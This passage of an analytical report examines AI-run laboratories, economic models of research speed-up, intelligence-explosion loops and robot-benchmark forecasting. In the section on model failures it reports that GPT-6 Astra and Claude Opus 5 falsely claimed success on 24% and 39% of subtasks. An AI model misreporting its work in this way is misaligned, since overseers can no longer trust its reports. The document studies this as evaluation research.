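The A-Lab team largely concedes the point about novelty in its correction. The two groups still disagree about what A-Lab made, even though experts on both sides have examined the X-ray patterns. Neither side disputes that the robots worked quickly, and Leeman and colleagues call the automation impressive. But A-Lab produced samples in those 17 days much faster than anyone could reliably identify them.

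The problem has since come up again with MatterGen, a Microsoft model that proposes new materials. It predicted a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that chemists then made. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt found that the product was a known disordered material already included in the model's training data.

### OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks

An autonomous laboratory can make faster progress by running more experiments or by learning more from each one:

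progress per month = experiments per month × average gain per experiment

Adding machines mainly raises the first number, while choosing better experiments raises the second. The two effects can be hard to separate, as in a project between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs a robotic laboratory in Boston.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis and Ginkgo's robots test them. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins without growing living cells, by combining DNA with lysate (the working contents of broken-up cells), salts, sugars and other chemicals. Each plate held four copies of 78 mixtures, along with controls. In six months, the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates.

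The best recipe made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe. That 40% reduction has two parts:

cost per gram = cost per litre of mixture ÷ grams of protein per litre

published recipe: $1,676 ÷ 2.4 = $698

new recipe: about $1,283 ÷ 3.04 = $422

The mixture became about 23% cheaper and produced 27% more protein. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the published recipe, and the new recipe used less of both. But GPT-5 didn't choose those amounts, because Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols, which put the same amount of lysate and DNA in every well. The cost of the chemicals that GPT-5 could vary fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein, which accounts for only $34 of the $276 saved per gram.

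GPT-5 probably contributed more by raising the yield, which spreads the cost of the lysate and DNA over more protein. Its effect on yield is also hard to isolate, because several things changed before the third of the five rounds that followed the initial designs. People improved the DNA and the way they prepared the lysate, and they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper describing the rival recipe. Results improved sharply in that round, and any of these changes could have helped. GPT-5 had suggested several of the rival recipe's important ingredients before it saw the paper, which is better evidence that its own ideas were useful.

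The main results include no run in which another method, such as random choice, used the same robots and number of plates. The $698 figure also comes from the earlier paper, and Smith and colleagues didn't remake that recipe with their own lysate and equipment, so differences between the laboratories may explain part of the gain.

The robots' contribution is clearer. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) estimates that an autonomous laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might take to run dozens. The robots would provide that advantage no matter how the mixtures were chosen.

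People also did much of the practical work:

- they prepared, loaded and unloaded the chemicals
- they changed stock solutions that the robots couldn't dispense accurately, which reduced the typical variation between copies from over 40% on some early plates to 17%
- they bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested
- they tested the best recipes by hand in small tubes, which is where the $422 figure comes from

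Only two of the 480 plates in the main rounds had fundamental design faults. In one, GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, and every test well contained only two sugars. The error rate was low partly because software checked each design first. The researchers generated twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail the check.

The recipe may not work equally well for other proteins. One of the top recipes was tried on 12 other proteins, and six reached levels visible in a standard laboratory test.

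### Google's tests with DNA

In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* announced two projects that connected agents to a biology laboratory. In one, described in *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026), agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a protein. The agents proposed about 1,000 candidates per round for two proteins, thrombin (found in blood) and myoglobin (found in muscle), and each round took about ten days. At $1 to $3 per candidate, the DNA and reagents for the roughly 4,400 strands would have cost about $4,400 to $13,200.

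| Round | New designs that bound thrombin | New designs that bound myoglobin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 167 (0%) | 20 of 196 (10.2%) |
| 2 | 54 of 208 (26.0%) | 9 of 244 (3.7%) |
| 3 | 131 of 311 (42.1%) | 184 of 549 (33.5%) |

In the agents' second round for myoglobin, only 19% of the strands that bound in a comparison test were specific to myoglobin, down from 75%. The agents had favoured a four-stranded fold that sticks to many proteins. An agent identified this cause from the sequencing data without human help. In the third round, the agents moved most of the designs to other shapes, and specificity recovered to 72%.

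More machines can't explain this improvement, because each round used a similar number of candidates and the same basic laboratory steps. But the rise from 0% to 42% for thrombin overstates what the agents learned. The first designs failed partly because they stuck to the extra DNA at their own ends, and Cutts and colleagues gave the agents better software after the first round. The change from the second round to the third is a fairer measure of what the agents learned, since they had the same kind of software in both.

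Google's agents clearly reacted to their results, but the evidence would be stronger with a control group that received shuffled results. Comparing the two groups would show how much the real measurements improved the agents' designs. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes an earlier test in which researchers shuffled the results that agents received to see whether the agents' choices changed, and found that those agents were insensitive to feedback.

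The share of designs that bind is also a poor indicator of how strongly they bind. In follow-up tests on thrombin, the strongest binders were improved versions of published designs, and entirely new designs bound much more weakly.

In a separate report on Google's work, 张 writes that researchers still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot, and that Google calls the system a research prototype.

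### The same robot with two ways of choosing

The most direct test of how well agents choose experiments is much smaller. Qin and colleagues gave one laboratory robot three target colours to match by mixing red, yellow and blue dye with water. Claude Opus 5 chose the mixtures in three runs, and Bayesian optimisation chose them in three others. Bayesian optimisation is a standard method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to pick the next experiment. Each run had 48 trials and took about four hours, with no human intervention.

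| Target | Trials needed by Claude | Trials needed by Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21 |
| 2 | 23 | 34 |
| 3 | 11 | No match in 48 |

Claude was not told that the task involved colour. It began with an equal mixture and then tried each liquid alone, while Bayesian optimisation began with 12 random mixtures. On the first two targets, Claude needed 11 fewer trials, about as many as the random mixtures, so a better starting set for Bayesian optimisation might have removed most of the difference. The third target is stronger evidence that Claude chose well throughout, but each method had only one run per target, so luck could matter a lot.

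An agent can also leave the routine choices to Bayesian optimisation. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an agent that sets up the optimisation and steps in when something needs interpretation. In a five-day chemistry project, this system raised a reaction's yield from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments. Partway through another project, it found and corrected a measurement fault.

Better choices about what to test can help even without repeated rounds of experiments. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the designs bound, so a laboratory would need to test only a few to find one that works. This kind of design has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target.

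### What carries over to robotics

Robotics and perception researchers both need to find the causes of physical faults. In Google's other October project, *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller et al., 2026), agents ran a robot with eight pipettes. The eighth seemed to deliver about 28% less dye than the others. It was also the only one that had stayed dry while the others mixed the dye, because the trough couldn't fit all eight. The agent repeated the test with the first pipette dry instead, and the shortfall moved to that one. The eighth pipette had been accurate, and the other seven were carrying extra dye on their inner walls.

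An agent that can design such a test could design a similar one for a robot arm that keeps missing its target, but it still needs good observations. In an earlier dilution test, the agent blamed poor mixing, and a person had to watch the video to see that dye was settling at the bottom and that some pipette tips were pressing against the floor of the wells.

Checking commands before a robot runs them should carry over to robotics research too. Delley and colleagues' system first tries each set of commands in a virtual copy of the laboratory. This stopped the agent from lowering all eight pipettes, which span 72.0 mm, into the 71.2 mm trough. But the copy mostly tracks positions, volumes and supplies, while a simulator for pin insertion must also predict friction and contact forces, which are much harder to get right.

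The larger difference is that laboratory robots mostly repeat motions that people have already worked out. GPT-5 chose what went into each well but never had to discover how to move a plate or use a pipette. In robotics research, the agent often has to improve the motion itself. 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reports that AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument through over 11,000 steps. Even that result is better evidence about organising long experiments than about learning new physical skills.

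Chemistry also makes repeated trials easier. A chemistry laboratory can start each test in a clean well and run hundreds at once, with several copies of each to average out the noise. A robot arm usually makes one attempt at a time and then has to restore the scene, which is why ENPIRE needed automatic resets. Another plate also costs far less than another robot station, so Ginkgo's number of trials is a poor guide to how many a robotics laboratory could run.

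Some newer laboratory projects are closer to robotics research. In *Self-Building Labs* (2026), an agent finds or makes models of the equipment, assembles them into a simulation and corrects their positions using a robot's colour and depth images. It then plans the robot's movements in the simulation and sends them to the real robot. These methods could make laboratory robots quicker to set up for a new experiment, and could also help set up robots elsewhere.

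## Economic models of how far faster research speeds up robotics

Language models can make some parts of robotics research many times faster and leave others almost unchanged. The overall speedup depends on how these parts combine. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three factors that matter in any field: the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Simple models that quantify these factors show which facts a forecast for robotics depends on, though they can't provide the forecast.

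### Amdahl's law

The simplest model comes from computing. Suppose a fraction s of a job can't go any faster, and the rest runs N times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up, S:

1/S = s + (1 − s)/N

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, considers a research project in which reading the literature and coming up with hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing both 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. In the Ambi Robotics trials, the agents' work was also a small share of the total time, since they developed fixes in ten hours and testing those fixes took ten days.

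With ENPIRE, we can work backwards from the measured speed-up to s. Eight robot stations cut the research on Push-T from about five hours to about two, so S is 2.5 and N is 8:

0.4 = s + (1 − s)/8

s = (0.4 − 0.125)/0.875 ≈ 0.31

About 31% of the work behaved as if it were serial, meaning that extra stations did nothing to shorten it. If that share stayed the same, more stations would soon stop helping:

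| Stations | Time to solve Push-T |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours (measured) |
| 4 | 2 hours 26 minutes (predicted) |
| 8 | 2 hours (measured) |
| 16 | 1 hour 47 minutes (predicted) |
| Unlimited | 1 hour 34 minutes (predicted) |

These predictions are only illustrative. Amdahl's law assumes that the total amount of work stays the same and that the stations divide their part of it perfectly, but neither was true of ENPIRE's agents. In larger teams they spent more time summarising each other's work, which a single agent doesn't have to do, so some of the 31% comes from coordination. Luck also matters in a search for good ideas, and a single comparison can't average it out.

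The times are also approximate. A true speed-up of 2 would imply a serial share of 43%, and a speed-up of 3 would imply 24%. For pin insertion, the same calculation gives a serial share of at most about 37%.

The 31% also describes the effect of adding stations, each with its own agent, to a laboratory, so it can't be used to predict the effect of keeping one robot and switching to a much faster or cleverer language model.

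### Thinking and experiments as complements

For that question we need a model that treats thinking and physical experiments as separate inputs. Let L be the amount of thinking that goes into research and E the number of physical experiments, and set both to 1 today. If research needs both and neither easily replaces the other, a reasonable formula for research output is:

R = 2/(1/L + 1/E)

Doubling both inputs doubles R, but doubling only the thinking raises it to 1.33, and ten times as much thinking raises it to 1.82. R can't exceed 2 however much thinking is added, because the number of experiments stays the same. With E held at 1, this is Amdahl's law again, with half of the work impossible to speed up.

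The limit of 2 depends on the formula, though. Economists often use a more general version, called a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. The first formula sets ρ to −1. As ρ rises toward 0, extra thinking makes up for missing experiments more easily. For any ρ below 0, R cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ), even with unlimited thinking.

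| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |

The choice of ρ changes the estimated speedup by less than a factor of two if the amount of thinking increases tenfold, but has a very large effect if it increases by a factor of thousands.

Most of the debate about ρ concerns AI research, where the scarce input is computing power rather than robot trials. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, reports that economists' estimates for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. The research group Epoch AI had earlier used a figure for US manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6, to argue that a purely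 software-driven acceleration would soon die out.

Forethought thinks that ρ in AI research is more likely between −0.2 and 0, and some of its reasons apply to robotics as well:

- The usual estimates come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, so nobody knows whether they hold for a change of a thousandfold.
- They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers, asked what would happen if all their colleagues were as good as the best one, gave a median guess of six times faster progress.
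- Bottlenecks look weaker over longer periods, perhaps because people find new ways of working that use more of whatever has become plentiful.

SimEX is a small example of that last point. It used a great deal of model time so that it needed only ten minutes on the robot.

Forethought also argues that when AI algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same kind on the same chips. This argument applies less well to robotics, because a better algorithm might let a robot learn from fewer attempts, but the arm would still take as long to make each one.

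There is little direct evidence on ρ, even for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two versions of the CES model to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power and researchers' labour could readily replace each other in one version but not in the other. I know of no equivalent estimate for robotics.

### Moving experiments into simulation

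The ceiling also rises if some of the experiments don't need a robot. The simplest way to include simulation is to count each simulated trial as some fraction of a real one:

E = P + qV

P is the number of physical trials, V is the number of simulated trials, and q is the value of a simulated trial relative to a physical one. With ρ = −1 and unlimited thinking, R can be at most 2E.

The RoboBuilder agents ran about 120 simulations for every robot that people built. If we take P as 1 and V as 120, the ceiling depends almost entirely on q:

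| Value of a simulated trial (q) | Effective experiments (E) | Ceiling on R |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 |
| 1% of a real trial | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 10% of a real trial | 13 | 26 |
| The same as a real trial | 121 | 242 |

Nobody has measured q, but experiments on physical robots suggest that it varies a lot. Ma and colleagues' simulated training carried over well to real pin insertion, while the programs that Jia and colleagues' agent developed in simulation mostly failed on a real arm. Two of the three coding agents that Xiao and colleagues tested solved Push-T only in simulation. Success on the robot doesn't measure q directly, since researchers can still learn from a policy that fails there. But a fast simulator is of little use if its results don't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

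SimEX, which combined simulated and real trials, did far better than practice only in simulation or only on the robot. This suggests that economic models should not simply add the two kinds of trial together. Each real trial could make the next round of simulated trials more useful, as the bench tests did for RoboBuilder.

So q seems to depend on P. A few well-chosen physical trials can support a very large number of simulated ones, and the ceiling could then be far above 2. Physical trials would still be hard to eliminate, particularly for tasks involving soft materials, wear or complicated contact, where today's simulators are least accurate.

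### How fast the software side is moving

L depends on language models, and by one measure they have started improving much faster. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in November 2026 (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen:

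loss = −(1/n) × the sum of log(probability the model gave to each of the n correct tokens)

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (lower is better), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

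In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

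Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, which matters a lot for research agents. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from somewhere else. The sevenfold figure therefore does not show that robotics research is about to go seven times faster, or even that language models are getting better at it seven times faster.

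The break in the trend may also be partly a one-off. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the gains from two years of ordinary research then appeared all at once. Broader measures of ability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers have suggested this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, but this is still a hypothesis.

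A smaller figure is probably more useful here. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's index of benchmark scores since that month. METR thinks AI probably drove much of the acceleration but has no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

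Anthropic's coding figures also show that a large gain in one task can produce a much smaller gain in overall output. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculates that this implies more than twice the output per researcher, assuming the new code is as good as the old.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the roughly twofold speed-up as evidence against strong bottlenecks. Computing power hasn't been growing any faster than before, so if bottlenecks were very strong, the extra AI labour shouldn't have helped much. In the formula above, with ρ at −1, progress could become 1.9 times as fast only if the amount of thinking had grown 19-fold. With ρ closer to 0, a much smaller increase would be enough. Davidson still finds it plausible that computing power will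 become a bottleneck later. METR (2026) takes a similar view of data, computing and experiments, but doesn't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

But AI researchers run their experiments on chips. The same twofold speed-up would be much more surprising in robotics, and nobody has yet measured one across the field.

### Data, hands and factories

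Many forecasts of very advanced AI assume that capable robots will soon follow. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that these forecasts rarely specify what has to be solved. It identifies three separate problems, and only part of the first concerns intelligence.

The first problem is a lack of data. Language models learned from an enormous supply of existing text, but no similar supply exists for robots. Google tried to collect robot data by running a room full of robot arms around the clock, but later closed the project. AI researchers could design better learning algorithms and simulators, but they would still need expensive real-world trials to find out whether these worked.

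The second problem is building good hands. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, while the well-known Shadow robot hand can carry 4 kg. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, compared with 94 sensors in one recent robot hand. Electric motors also scale down poorly, which makes it hard to build strong, quick fingers. ARIA, a British research agency, is funding work on electronic skin and artificial muscles to get around these limits. AI could suggest materials and designs for both, but someone would still have to test whether a sensor survives a month of heavy use.

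The third problem is building and testing prototypes. Inference Magazine expects good AI to reduce the number of rounds of prototyping but not eliminate them, and says the main uncertainty is how much of the work physics simulations can take over. This is the same question as the value of q.

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues more specifically in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that videos of people using their hands leave out what the hands feel. Collecting more video won't supply that information, although some companies hope humanoid robots will learn dexterity this way. Engineers have decades of experience in recording and processing sound and images but no comparable tradition for touch.

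Ma and colleagues' pin-insertion results partly support Brooks, since force sensing made the real arm much more reliable. They also suggest a limit to his argument. Fingertip force readings were enough for a tight fit, so many useful factory jobs may not need anything close to a human hand.

A reader of the Inference Magazine article makes the best argument against it. People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, and have used remote-controlled robots to fold sheets and clear tables. An AI as good as a person at this could operate existing robots without first doing years of robotics research. Jia and colleagues' tests support this argument, because GPT-6 Astra used ordinary robot arms to assemble parts and throw objects at a target. It was very slow, but because of the speed of the software rather than the hardware.

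I think both sides are partly right. The remote-control argument shows that today's robots could do far more than they do now, but not that they could do everything a person can. Full automation of physical work would need robots that could, or a lot of specialised machinery.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), another rough note, Forethought accepts much of the case for delay but differs on what happens after it. Forethought expects the automation of physical work to start after AI has begun to rapidly speed up its own development, and to go more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model almost immediately, but making millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

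In the first stage Forethought describes, AI directs human workers, giving them real-time advice and reorganising whole factories. Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output about tenfold. In research, it would mean more experiments even before robots improve. RoboBuilder already worked a little like this, with people doing the bench tests that Claude requested.

Next come factories in which robots make more robots. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. Forethought estimates that self-replicating factories could double it in about a year, based on two rough calculations:

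1. US manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, so it could reproduce that capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this by a factor of two to four.
2. A $100,000 humanoid that did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months. The cost of new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and cheaper AI labour brings it back to about one.

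After that, experience would make robots cheaper to build. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it takes three, as in the economy as a whole, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. In a little over five years there would be 512 times as many robots, and the number would be doubling every six weeks. Forethought thinks the shortest possible doubling time could be days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies and rats.

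This calculation ignores raw material shortages and any decision to slow down. It also assumes that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. The research agents in the experiments above were still working on that problem, so Forethought's estimate is of little use for predicting how long it will take to solve. The estimate also doesn't settle the argument about hands, because a person or a special machine would still have to do any step in making robots that the robots can't do.

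If the number of robots grew like this, more stations would allow more trials each year, so physical experiments would no longer be the fixed input in the complements model. But ENPIRE's results suggest that the gain from adding stations could be well below proportional, at least for research on a single task.

### Whether better robots speed up AI research

In cross-domain bootstrapping, language models speed up progress in robotics. Robotics could also speed up progress in language models, mainly through chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops in which AI helps improve AI, and only the third needs robots.

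| Loop | What AI would automate | Main delay | Forethought's odds that the loop could accelerate by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Chip research and design | Many months to update factories and make chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

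The odds are rough, and they assume that AI has fully automated the work in question and that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Chip production does well on this test because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as much, and any improvement in the robots adds to that. The same robots could also build the power plants that AI needs.

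However, Forethought expects chip production to be the last loop that AI automates, partly because AI progress in robotics has been slow. So robots might matter a great deal to AI research in the long run but hardly at all in the next few years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls an acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can keep it going without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Robots would matter most if software progress alone couldn't sustain the acceleration for lack of computing power, because they could build chip factories to supply more.

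Robotics researchers can use a better language model on the day of its release by switching their agents to it. A better robot today would take longer to affect AI research, because it would first have to help build a factory, the factory would have to make chips, and someone would have to train a model on them. None of the robots in the experiments described so far helped to make chips.

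## Whether advances in robot ability are becoming harder to forecast

Fast progress can still be predictable. If robots improved at the same high rate every month, forecasters could extend the trend. Forecasting gets harder when new results fall further from the trend, or when the trend changes without warning.

A jump is the progress that a new result adds beyond the earlier trend, measured in years at the trend's old rate:

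jump in years = (new result − level the earlier trend predicted for that date) ÷ earlier trend's gain per year

A result that falls on the trend has a jump of zero, and one that comes two years earlier than the trend predicted has a jump of two years. Percentage scores work poorly for this calculation because they can't pass 100, and researchers replace a benchmark once it becomes too easy. The calculation needs a single scale that covers both old and new benchmarks.

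### Forty-four robot policies on one scale

Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, built such a scale from 395,092 trials on four simulation benchmarks: LIBERO, SimplerEnv, RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboDojo. The trials cover 44 policies released between December 2022 and October 2026. Forty-one are VLAs or world-action models, which also predict how the scene will change. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, are language models that steer the robot live.

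Each policy gets a capability rating and each task a difficulty rating, in points like those used to rank chess players:

odds of success = 10^((capability + benchmark adjustment − difficulty) / 400)

The adjustment accounts for policies that do unusually well on one benchmark, often because developers trained them for it. Without an adjustment, a policy has even odds of success on a task with the same rating and a 91% expected score on a task rated 400 points lower. A policy that gains 120 points doubles its odds of success. Policies tested on two benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks, just as students who sit two exams make it possible to compare the exams.

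To check the scale, the researchers hid a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from its other results. The predicted average score was off by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for guessing the other policies' average. The links between one-armed and two-armed benchmarks were weaker, and predicting RoboTwin results from LIBERO alone was less accurate than guessing the other policies' average.

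| Trend | Points gained per year | Time to double the odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| All 44 policies | 171 | 8.5 months |
| Best policy, December 2022 to June 2026 | 69 | 21 months |
| Best policy, June to October 2026 | 727 | 2 months |

### GPT-6 Astra as a worked example

In June 2026 the best policy was G0.5, a VLA rated 1821. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September, 80 days later, and its rating is 1953.

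level predicted by the earlier trend: 1821 + 69 × 80/365 ≈ 1836

jump: (1953 − 1836) ÷ 69 ≈ 1.7 years

The size of the jump is very uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's rating could plausibly be from 1857 to 2053, which would make the jump between four months and three years. The earlier trend is estimated from only a few record-setting policies, and if its true rate were 232 points a year, the top of the estimated range, the jump would also be about four months. Part of the 1.7-year jump also came from another policy, the VLA Xiaomi-R1, which had already reached 1871 in July.

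The choice of trend matters even more. At the rate since June, the best policy should have reached about 1980 by 4 September, so GPT-6 Astra was slightly below the trend. That faster trend could only be calculated later, since it includes policies released in October.

### Whether language models broke the trend

Yang and colleagues tried each record-setting policy as the point where the trend bends. With the bend at G0.5, the fitted line typically missed the records by 14 points. With the bend at GPT-6 Astra, it missed by 58, not much better than the 71 for a straight line. GPT-6 Astra set only one of the eight records from G0.5 onward, and dedicated robot policies set the rest. Language models steering robots therefore didn't start the acceleration.

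Language models may have contributed to the acceleration in other ways. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) build on pretrained vision-language models, and some developers may have used research agents. The meta-analysis measures neither effect, so the acceleration is compatible with cross-domain bootstrapping but is not evidence for it.

In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65% on RoboDojo, where the best policy in the meta-analysis scored 42%. The best score had been rising at about 70 percentage points a year since July, so the new score was roughly three months ahead of an already fast trend. Yang and colleagues left Fable 5.2 out of their calculations because Anthropic had not published results for each task.

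*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from the robot-policy evaluation company Playground, gives language models a larger role. Playground's index measures the odds that one policy outscores another on the same benchmark. The leading policy's odds against π0, an older VLA, doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September. The language models Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points in eight days, about a year of progress at the earlier rate. Playground finds that dedicated robot models are still improving at that earlier rate.

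The two analyses differ on when the acceleration began and what caused it. They rate different sets of policies and measure different odds, which may explain some of the difference. Yang and colleagues tested their scale on hidden results and documented it in more detail, but Playground's index includes the November models.

### What the best models still get wrong

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested ten models on Embodied Agent Arena, a set of 1,000 cases drawn from 32 existing sources and one new benchmark. Some cases ask questions about images, while others require the model to plan a procedure or control a simulated robot. These are the results for four of the models:

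| Model | Spatial questions | Planning tasks | Manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Astra | 69.4% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 48.4% | 47.8% |

The best manipulation score was below 50%. Models often completed the early steps and then dropped an object, put it in the wrong place or stopped too soon. The three models with downloadable weights answered about half the spatial questions correctly but completed at most 21% of the manipulation tasks. Each model attempted the planning and manipulation tasks only once, so small differences in those scores may be due to chance.

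In *RoboARCade*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models 22 long simulated tasks, such as loading a plate into a laboratory machine and starting it. GPT-6 Astra completed 49.8% of the subtasks, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 43.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 14.0%. Misunderstanding the scene accounted for the final failure on only 2% to 6% of attempted subtasks. The models failed much more often because they chose a poor method or carried out a good one imprecisely.

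The models were also poor at assessing their own work. GPT-6 Astra wrongly reported success on 24% of the subtasks it attempted, and Claude Opus 5 did so on 39%. Giving GPT-6 Astra more information about a task improved its overall score but did not reduce these false reports.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models on six tasks with physical arms, with a limit of 40 actions per attempt. The best average score, which gives credit for partial progress, was 48.4%. Models knocked objects off the table, bumped a safe shut before filling it, and squeezed a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. In 180 attempts at standing bottles upright, they stood one bottle up six times and never stood up two. GPT-6 Astra graded all the attempts from video, and the errors Sharma and colleagues found are a reason to treat a model's grading with some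 caution.

### The case that jumps are harder to foresee

The best direct evidence comes from testing old trends against later results. Yang and colleagues fitted straight lines to the policies available at three dates and compared each line with later policies.

| Data up to | Later policies | Average shortfall of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 28 | 140 points |
| January 2026 | 24 | 106 points |
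| April 2026 | 17 | 162 points |

The last forecast extended only about seven months ahead but missed by more than the first, which extended up to 16 months. That suggests forecasting got harder, although the same recent policies contribute to the errors of all three lines, and individual policies vary widely.

There was also little warning in the data, since an accelerating curve fitted policies released before July 2026 no better than a straight line did. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models, identifies a general weakness of such extrapolations, which is that they leave out what drives the trend, including the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Cross-domain bootstrapping would cause the same problem for robotics forecasts.

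Language models add a new source of surprise to robotics. In the RoboDojo trials run by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.88% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which came out five months later and used the same controls, succeeded 22.48% of the time, more than any dedicated policy. Someone who followed only robotics companies would have missed this improvement, because it came with the release of a general model and needed no new robot or new training data from the people running the benchmark.

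Playground suspects that AI companies have since begun fine-tuning their models for robot use, though its public results can't confirm this. If so, a robotics project that outsiders couldn't see was behind the November results. Public benchmarks usually include a model only after its release, so several months of private progress can appear in a single day.

Small improvements in per-step accuracy can also have large effects on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 1% of attempts. At 95% it finishes 36%, and at 98% it finishes 67%. Real models can recover from some mistakes, so the true curve is less steep, but the full-task score can still stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly.

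Leet and colleagues found a physical example in a bowl-stacking task. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it was holding a bowl or had closed on nothing. Trying to lift the bowl was the reliable way to check. The five stronger models did this consistently and completed the task in at least 70% of attempts, while the four weaker models completed it in at most 25%.

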